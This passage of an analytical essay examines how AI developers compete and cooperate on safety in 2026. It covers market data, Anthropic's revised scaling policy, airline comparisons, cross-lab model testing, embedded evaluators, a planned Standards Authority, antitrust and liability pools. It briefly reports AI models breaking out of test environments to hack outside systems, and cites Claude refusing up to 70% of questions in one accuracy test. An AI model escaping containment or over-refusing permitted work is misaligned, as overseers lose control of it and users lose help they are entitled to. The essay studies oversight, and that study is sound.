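Anthropic's gain in March, just after the designation, was its largest to that point. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) concludes that businesses "shrugged it off", though a judge had by then temporarily blocked the designation. In May, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI.

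Anthropic's growth was already speeding up before the dispute, so it isn't clear evidence that businesses rewarded the company for its principles. Anthropic may also have taken few customers from OpenAI. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 16% of businesses were already paying for both. From January to April, Anthropic gained 14.9 percentage points and OpenAI lost 3.6, so OpenAI's net loss could account for at most a quarter of Anthropic's gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that Ramp's data also skew towards American companies and don't measure how much each one uses or spends.

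The dispute was also a poor test of demand for safety. Refusing some military uses may be admirable, but it doesn't make a model less likely to hack into a computer. One very large customer had moved its contract in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI, because Anthropic insisted on restrictions.

### After the breaches

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July was a better opportunity for Anthropic, a rival that sold itself as safer. Anthropic's researchers at first took the attack as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, but within days the company had to disclose break-ins by its own models.

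Neither company's breaches had an obvious effect on Ramp's figures. Between April and October, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 10.4 percentage points, and the share paying OpenAI rose by 8.3. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew fastest in October, from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month, although rivals have criticised its safety practices. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, attributes this growth to its coding product and a popular agent.

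These figures could miss a reaction among the biggest spenders. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers. If a few of them cut their spending sharply but kept paying something, the share of businesses paying would not change. But in October both companies' sales of model usage to Ramp's customers still grew slightly, so there is no sign of a general retreat.

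Recruits may care more about safety than customers do, since some join a company because of it. They may also leave if the company disappoints them. Hindustan Times reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he feared that AI developers, including Anthropic, were creating systems that could improve themselves and wipe out humanity. One resignation is weak evidence about recruitment, but it suggests that a reputation for safety can attract people who hold the company to it. Insurers could also reward careful developers with lower premiums, but they would first need a way to identify them. The nuclear operators' insurer uses INPO's inspection reports for this purpose.

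### A rival's failure as an opportunity

A developer that uses safety as a selling point may not want its rivals to become safer. Suppose that when a rival has an accident, the developer gains $200 million of business from it but loses $150 million because people trust AI less, for a net gain of $50 million. Teaching the rival something that lowered its yearly risk of an accident by one percentage point would reduce the developer's expected gains by $500,000 a year, in addition to the cost of teaching.

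A company that earns a premium by standing out on safety has a commercial reason to keep the useful details of its safeguards to itself. This weakens the argument that competition will spread good practice, because the race to the top works best for safeguards that a company is happy to see copied. The incentive doesn't mean that Anthropic or any other developer hopes for accidents. Anthropic's staff may care about safety for its own sake, and an accident might be bad enough to hurt every developer.

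### A pause that depends on competitors

On 24 February 2026, three days before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Anthropic revised its scaling policy in a way that showed another limit of acting alone. The 2023 version had said the company would delay development that might be dangerous. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, says that if only careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

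Anthropic gives two other reasons for the revision. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. One company might also be unable to implement some of the protections Anthropic had planned for later models. It cites a RAND report that found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

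These reasons are sensible, but the condition about competitors is weakest in a close race, when it matters most. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for three months and stay ahead. If the top two are two weeks apart, neither has a significant lead, so the rule requires neither to stop. If every developer copied the rule, none would be required to pause in a close race. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and its delay that November shows that it sometimes will, but rivals can't rely on this as they could on a promise.

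The change departed more from the policy's spirit than from its terms. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the section on competitors. The company did add public risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

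If a race to the top led other developers to copy Anthropic's first policy, they may also copy its retreat from that policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, raises this worry but concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States in the same week that Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. Customers can't enforce a promise they don't know about, and most of Claude's new users were probably reacting to the quarrel over military use and had never heard of the scaling policy.

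### Why airlines keep quiet

Airlines have been much more reluctant than AI developers to use safety as a selling point. Voss (2010), then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, wrote in *Gentlemen's Agreement* that airlines had always had an understanding not to speak ill of each other's safety efforts. An American Airlines spokesman told The Holmes Report that "you do it; you don't talk about it" (*Fear of Flying*, 1989). The company advertised its skilled mechanics and let passengers infer that its planes were safe. Other airlines left the subject to their trade association.

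Airlines' custom of not advertising safety probably predates the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in December 1988. Only months after the bombing, the trade association's spokesman said that it was historically unusual for an airline to talk about safety on its own. *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) dates the custom to the bombing, which came after Pan Am had advertised itself as the safest and most secure airline.

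The custom of not advertising safety protects each airline from the effects of its own boasts as well as its rivals'. An airline that boasts about safety and then has a crash looks worse than one that said nothing. Boasting also reminds passengers that planes crash, which may reduce demand for all airlines. Savage cites research on Taiwan which found that after a crash, the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, while demand for other airlines temporarily fell by about 5%. Some passengers may have switched airlines, but rivals still lost business overall, so they had little to gain by drawing attention to the crash.

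One exception was Kiwi, a small discount carrier. According to the blog Fly the Branded Skies, Kiwi advertised its "perfect safety record" after people began to associate it with ValuJet, another discount carrier that had just had a terrible crash. American regulators later shut Kiwi down for safety violations.

AI developers don't share the airlines' custom of not competing on safety. Anthropic billed itself for years as the safer alternative, and ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's messaging about its Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The developers came closest to a gentlemen's agreement in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company each agreed that development needed to slow, which Hindustan Times calls a rare truce.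 But they were agreeing that AI in general was dangerous, while airlines avoid telling their customers that flying is.

AI developers have less reason than airlines to keep quiet about safety. Airline passengers fear dying in the next crash, but chatbot users have had little to fear personally from a break-in during a test. Talking about danger may also suit a company that wants investors and governments to take its technology seriously. And safety gives a company with a small consumer audience a way to stand out against ChatGPT, much as it did for Kiwi.

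I don't think AI developers should copy the airlines' silence about safety, at least for now. Airlines can stay silent because a regulator can ground a dangerous carrier and investigators publish the causes of accidents. Voss thought even airlines should speak up, because some went far beyond the legal minimum and a competitor that did only the minimum could undercut them on cost. He wanted the industry to jointly set higher standards and call out companies that refused to meet them.

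### Competing while sharing incident data

Airlines share much of what they know about safety. Econlib's *The Regulator as an Industry Ally* notes that airlines and manufacturers spend millions of dollars a year on safety methods but don't guard them as industrial secrets. Airlines can learn from each other's accidents while competing on fares, schedules and seats, which passengers can easily compare.

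Exchanging incident records could benefit AI developers even if each gains a little from a rival's failure. In the opening example, when each firm gained $50 million from a rival's accident, making all five firms safer was still worth $3 million a year to each. That was less than the $8 million cost of the safety practice, but a written account of what went wrong may cost far less. If exchanging records reduced the risk by as much as the practice did, a developer would benefit from joining if taking part cost it less than $3 million a year. If a developer gained more than $125 million from each rival's accident, joining wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free.

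A developer would gain even more by reading the others' records and withholding its own, so the exchange has to exclude members that don't contribute. But a company can hide an incident or fail to notice it. In July, Anthropic searched its own test runs and missed a break-in from January. Outside evaluators with access to each developer's systems could catch some omissions. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both pledged such access in September.

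Developers could still compete on safety if customers had better evidence than advertising. If the same evaluators ran the same tests on every developer and published the results, a careful company could charge more for a better score. It could also share its incident records without losing that advantage, because a rival would still have to spend money to fix the faults they revealed. The shared rules would need to set a minimum that binds every company, including those whose customers buy on price. Otherwise a developer could join the exchange of incident records, learn which precautions its rivals were paying for, and undercut them by skipping those.

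## Attempts by AI developers to police each other

AI developers have a reason to object when a rival skimps on safety. By early December 2026 they had criticised each other in public, tested each other's models, exchanged information about dangers and planned a joint standards body, but no careless developer had yet faced a definite penalty as a result.

### Criticism of xAI

On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish with a major model. The day before, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". He said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. He conceded that the other companies' practices had problems too, but said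 they at least tried to assess their models before release and document the findings.

xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and reports for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 that autumn. The criticism may have helped. But European Union rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, so the law is at least as good an explanation.

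A safety report didn't prevent the next scandal, which began in late December 2025 when users of X got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, but Reuters reporters found in February that Grok sometimes still did.

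Rival developers don't seem to have taken any joint action over the images. Google, which makes a competing model, had the means to act because it also runs an app store. Three American senators asked Google and Apple to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both apps stayed. By removing the apps, Google would have risked a fight with Musk and an accusation that it was using its store to hurt a competitor. X introduced its restrictions after governments had stepped in.

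Criticism can also reach a company through the people it wants to hire. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Losing recruits hurts a company because good researchers are scarce, but the reported effect rests on Amodei's own account, and he gives no example. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The tactic also can't put much pressure on a company whose recruits don't mind if it lacks the practice.

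### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests, so that the results would show how the model itself behaved and not just how well a filter worked.

Neither company's models clearly did better overall. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers. If each company had tested only its own models, it might have treated their tendency to refuse or guess as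 normal.

The companies' testing of each other's models resembles INPO's use of inspectors from other utilities. However, the models were already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass the developer but couldn't hold back a release. Both companies had agreed to take part. The arrangement didn't cover xAI's models, and nobody could make xAI join. The companies called the exercise a pilot.

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic still got in the way. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service. It said it would continue to allow access for safety tests. Competitors can apparently keep access for safety tests separate from general access, at least when both want to.

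### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in their models, threats to those models, and worrying new capabilities.

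Like the database of terrorist content, this exchange requires little of members, so it is weak evidence that they would enforce more demanding rules. The breaches of 2026 also raise a question about how well it works. OpenAI found a compromise in its research systems on 5 July, but Anthropic says it began searching its own tests upon OpenAI's public announcement, more than two weeks later. If the Forum's private channel carried an earlier warning, that warning doesn't seem to have prompted a search. OpenAI may not yet have understood what it had found, or its lawyers may have wanted to say nothing until they understood it.

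The Forum has no power to punish a member. The planned Standards Authority would have more power to enforce its standards and might test models itself, according to 李's Chinese account of the plans, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

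Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in the span of nine hours. Endorsing a slower pace is much vaguer than letting in an evaluator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction without committing to a date or to a list of documents an outsider could read. Four days later, ABC News added in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

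METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's systems, according to the account of the breaches. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR also reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI helping with the work. A company trying to look cautious might have preferred not to publish that estimate.

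The access still falls short of the promise. thezvi writes that the labs have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property and partly because full access is expensive and annoying. I find the first reason understandable, since an evaluator who moves between OpenAI and Anthropic could accidentally carry a training method from one to the other. But withholding access for this reason lets the company decide which secrets are commercial, and a dangerous experiment may well be commercially sensitive too.

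The developers also choose their evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes legally requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, though a developer could still look for a lenient one.

### The White House accord

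On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord also recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The president called the AI developers' voluntary accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord itself, but it might gain some legal weight through the FTC, because a developer that advertised its compliance without having an auditor would be taking a risk. Perversely, a developer that signed and then kept quiet about it would be safer.

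The accord included Meta and xAI, which the other efforts had mostly missed. But its breadth may also reflect how little it required. According to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a plan for a standards body under government oversight, and the plan then stalled. Both companies were willing to sign a voluntary accord. In early December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, reported no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

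### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious attempt is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in the autumn of 2026. The plan goes back to Hassabis's proposal of 14 July for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator (金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026)). The authority would test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis wrote that the industry would have to provide substantial funding to attract good technical staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests need.

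OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources in a second article from The Information, published on 24 September, and from other outlets' accounts of it. The companies had not published a charter, so any of these details could change.

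The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports a disagreement over whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the working group thought it lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

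Defining what the old promises require may be the most useful of these jobs. A company can say that it tests for dangerous capabilities and mean anything from an afternoon of questions to months of work by specialists. If the Authority required a minimum number of hours and a written result, outsiders could at least tell whether a company had done the required testing.

It was undecided which companies would have to join. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might cover them if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks that define frontier models, so its founders would help decide which companies have to submit to evaluation.

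Penalties were just as vague, since nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It could presumably publish a bad result or expel a member. Expulsion would hurt if customers, insurers or the government required membership, but there was no sign that they would.

I think at least one news aggregator was mistaken in reporting that the Authority launched in October. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the companies' target as the end of 2026 or early 2027, and the other accounts repeat that date. When Amodei summed up progress on his September plan at the end of November, he mentioned the embedded evaluators and the White House accord but no new authority. Axios's list of developments since September didn't include one either. The companies seem to have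 still been choosing people in late September, when former officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations were under consideration for chief executive and the working group had not yet approached everybody on its lists. An October launch would have been well ahead of schedule and would probably have drawn attention.

The companies had originally wanted a federal role in oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told them to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later, but the government was waiting for an agreement that a few large competitors could block.

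### Copying the brokers, the nuclear operators or their insurance

Calling the Authority a FINRA for AI may overstate its strength, because the plan gives it work like FINRA's without the legal power behind it. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker can't avoid a strict examiner by resigning. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

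| Feature | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary, but every nuclear operator joined | Undecided |
| Who checks members | FINRA's own staff | INPO's staff and experts on loan from other members | Outside testers and auditors; possibly its own staff |
| Government's role | The SEC supervises FINRA | The nuclear regulator oversees the plants separately | None at first |
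| Strongest penalty | A ban from the business | Suspension, which could cost a member its insurance | Not set out |

INPO is closer to what developers could build on their own, since operators joined it without a law requiring them to. An AI version would send engineers from several developers into another developer's offices, grade what they found and show the grades to all the chief executives. The engineers would know which shortcuts a team under pressure is likely to take, but they would also see training methods that are very valuable to their own employers. Outside evaluators reduce this problem, but developers are already reluctant to show them everything.

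INPO's grades would be easier for AI developers to copy. For example, evaluators could rate how well each company contains its test environments and read out the ranking at a private meeting without revealing any company's secrets. I expect this would matter to chief executives who have publicly called for more caution. But INPO could also rely on an insurer and on a regulator that could close a plant, and a developer ranked last would currently face neither.

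A liability pool could give AI developers a financial reason to care about each other's safety. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) argues from the nuclear precedent that frontier developers should be required to insure against catastrophes, because a company can cause more damage than it could pay for. Developers could also share the largest losses, as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act.

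Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. If the developer responsible has to pay for all of it, and can afford to, halving a 2% yearly risk of such an accident saves it $100 million a year in expected damages. Suppose instead that it pays the first $1 billion and five developers, including itself, split the rest equally. The developer responsible then pays $2.8 billion and each of the others pays $1.8 billion. The same precaution now saves the developer that takes it only $28 million a year, but saves each rival $18 million, compared with $1.5 million in the original five-firm example.

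Like Price-Anderson, the pool weakens each member's incentive to prevent accidents, but by less than when 95 reactors share the bill, because the member at fault still pays more than a quarter of it. The members could reduce this effect further by charging a larger share to developers with poor inspection results.

Careful developers would be reluctant to join a pool voluntarily, since they would be agreeing to pay for careless ones. A pool would therefore probably have to be required by law, and at least one developer might object to such a law. Amodei wants companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault, which an equal split ignores. A law could meet this objection by letting the pool pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer at fault, if that developer is still solvent.

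### Antitrust law

Two rival AI developers that agree to delay their next models are restricting what they sell, and American antitrust law treats such agreements with great suspicion, perhaps even when the developers have good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, and said that argument belonged in Congress.

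*10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), traces the new discussion of such pacts to Amodei's September essay. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

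The antitrust risk is greatest for the measures that would have the most effect. Publishing a common method for testing models, or a form for reporting incidents, carries less risk because each company remains free to release what it likes. An agreement on the date or size of the next training run is riskier because it limits that freedom. Sanctions are risky too. If Google and Microsoft jointly refused to rent computers to a developer that had failed an audit, the developer could call it a boycott by competitors.

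Developers can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. They can act separately and in public, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, although a court might still look for a private understanding behind it. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular plan. They can also lobby together for a law, which the courts protect even when the law would benefit them, and a developer that delays a model because a statute requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. Antitrust risk is therefore a good reason to involve the government, but it gives developers little reason to refuse to share incident reports.

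### Developers who stay out

An agreement among three American companies leaves out Chinese developers and anyone who modifies a downloadable model. A hacker can remove such a model's safeguards without being audited. If the careful companies slow down, customers and talent might move to their competitors.

Amodei's reply on China is that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. He says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might close the lead.

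A six-month lead leaves less time for delay than the reply suggests. Amodei proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build the next one. A company that trained two such models a year would wait four to six months, which could use up the entire lead. It would lose less in practice because its researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up less of the lead, but it can't be repeated indefinitely unless Chinese developers slow down too or the export controls slow them.

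Open models are harder to police. The Standards Authority might eventually test open models before release, which could help because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But a developer outside the Authority could release one anyway. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan and said the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can remove their guardrails.

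An agreement among the leading companies can still help. If the most dangerous capabilities continue to appear first at the largest companies, those companies' precautions protect the public during the months before others catch up. Software companies could use that time to repair weaknesses that the new models find. An agreement gives less protection against dangers that can't be repaired this way.

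### Whether self-policing displaces public oversight

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings seriously and therefore stop giving him so much power. Bill Gates also said that September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

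One danger is that legislators see an industry body and conclude that they can move on to other issues. 李 quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such organisations solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public worry. A weak Authority could be worse than none if it led Congress to wait.

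The companies can answer that nobody was offering them public oversight in 2026. The White House had asked for an industry consensus first, and Congress had passed no law establishing such oversight. A working Authority would produce tests, definitions and trained auditors that a federal agency could take over.

I think this is a good answer if the companies keep asking for the law while they build the Authority. They could make that easy to check by writing into the Authority's charter that it will hand over its testing records to a federal regulator once one exists, and that no member will cite it as a reason to oppose a bill. They could also publish each member's results, whereas INPO keeps its members' results secret. Reporting on the plan does not cover whether they intend to do these things.

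### Amodei's case for a law

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei concludes that voluntary action alone is not enough. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he writes (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). InfoCom reports that he welcomed the White House accord but wanted a legal mandate because he thought a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

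Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 5% chance. With five careful developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2.5%. If one of them turns careless, it rises to 6.9%, with most of the risk coming from that company. If all five are careless, it is about 23%. The four careful companies therefore keep the risk well below 23%, which is a reason not to dismiss voluntary measures. But even if those four were perfectly safe, the careless one would keep the risk at 5%.

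Amodei proposes five elements for a law:

- Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as of selling them.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help develop the next one.
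- The government could block the training or use of a model that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. The other developers made less detailed requests the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Under their plan, labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

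Anthropic's conduct supports his argument in a way he may not have intended. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days, while he wants the law to require everyone to wait at least 60. He may think 14 days is enough for a first trial, but the gap also roughly indicates how far even a willing developer will go alone.

Still, a law wouldn't make compliance universal. Chinese developers would not be subject to it, and American ones could obey its wording without serving its purpose. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and suspects that a determined company could game a required risk report without much difficulty. Someone would also have to decide what counts as failing a compulsory test. Unlike the voluntary schemes, though, a law would give an official the power to say no to a company that hasn't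 agreed to listen.

Some legislators want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such systems first and believes companies can build them safely.

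The prospects for a law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to try to pass a bill even though the White House may not welcome it. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
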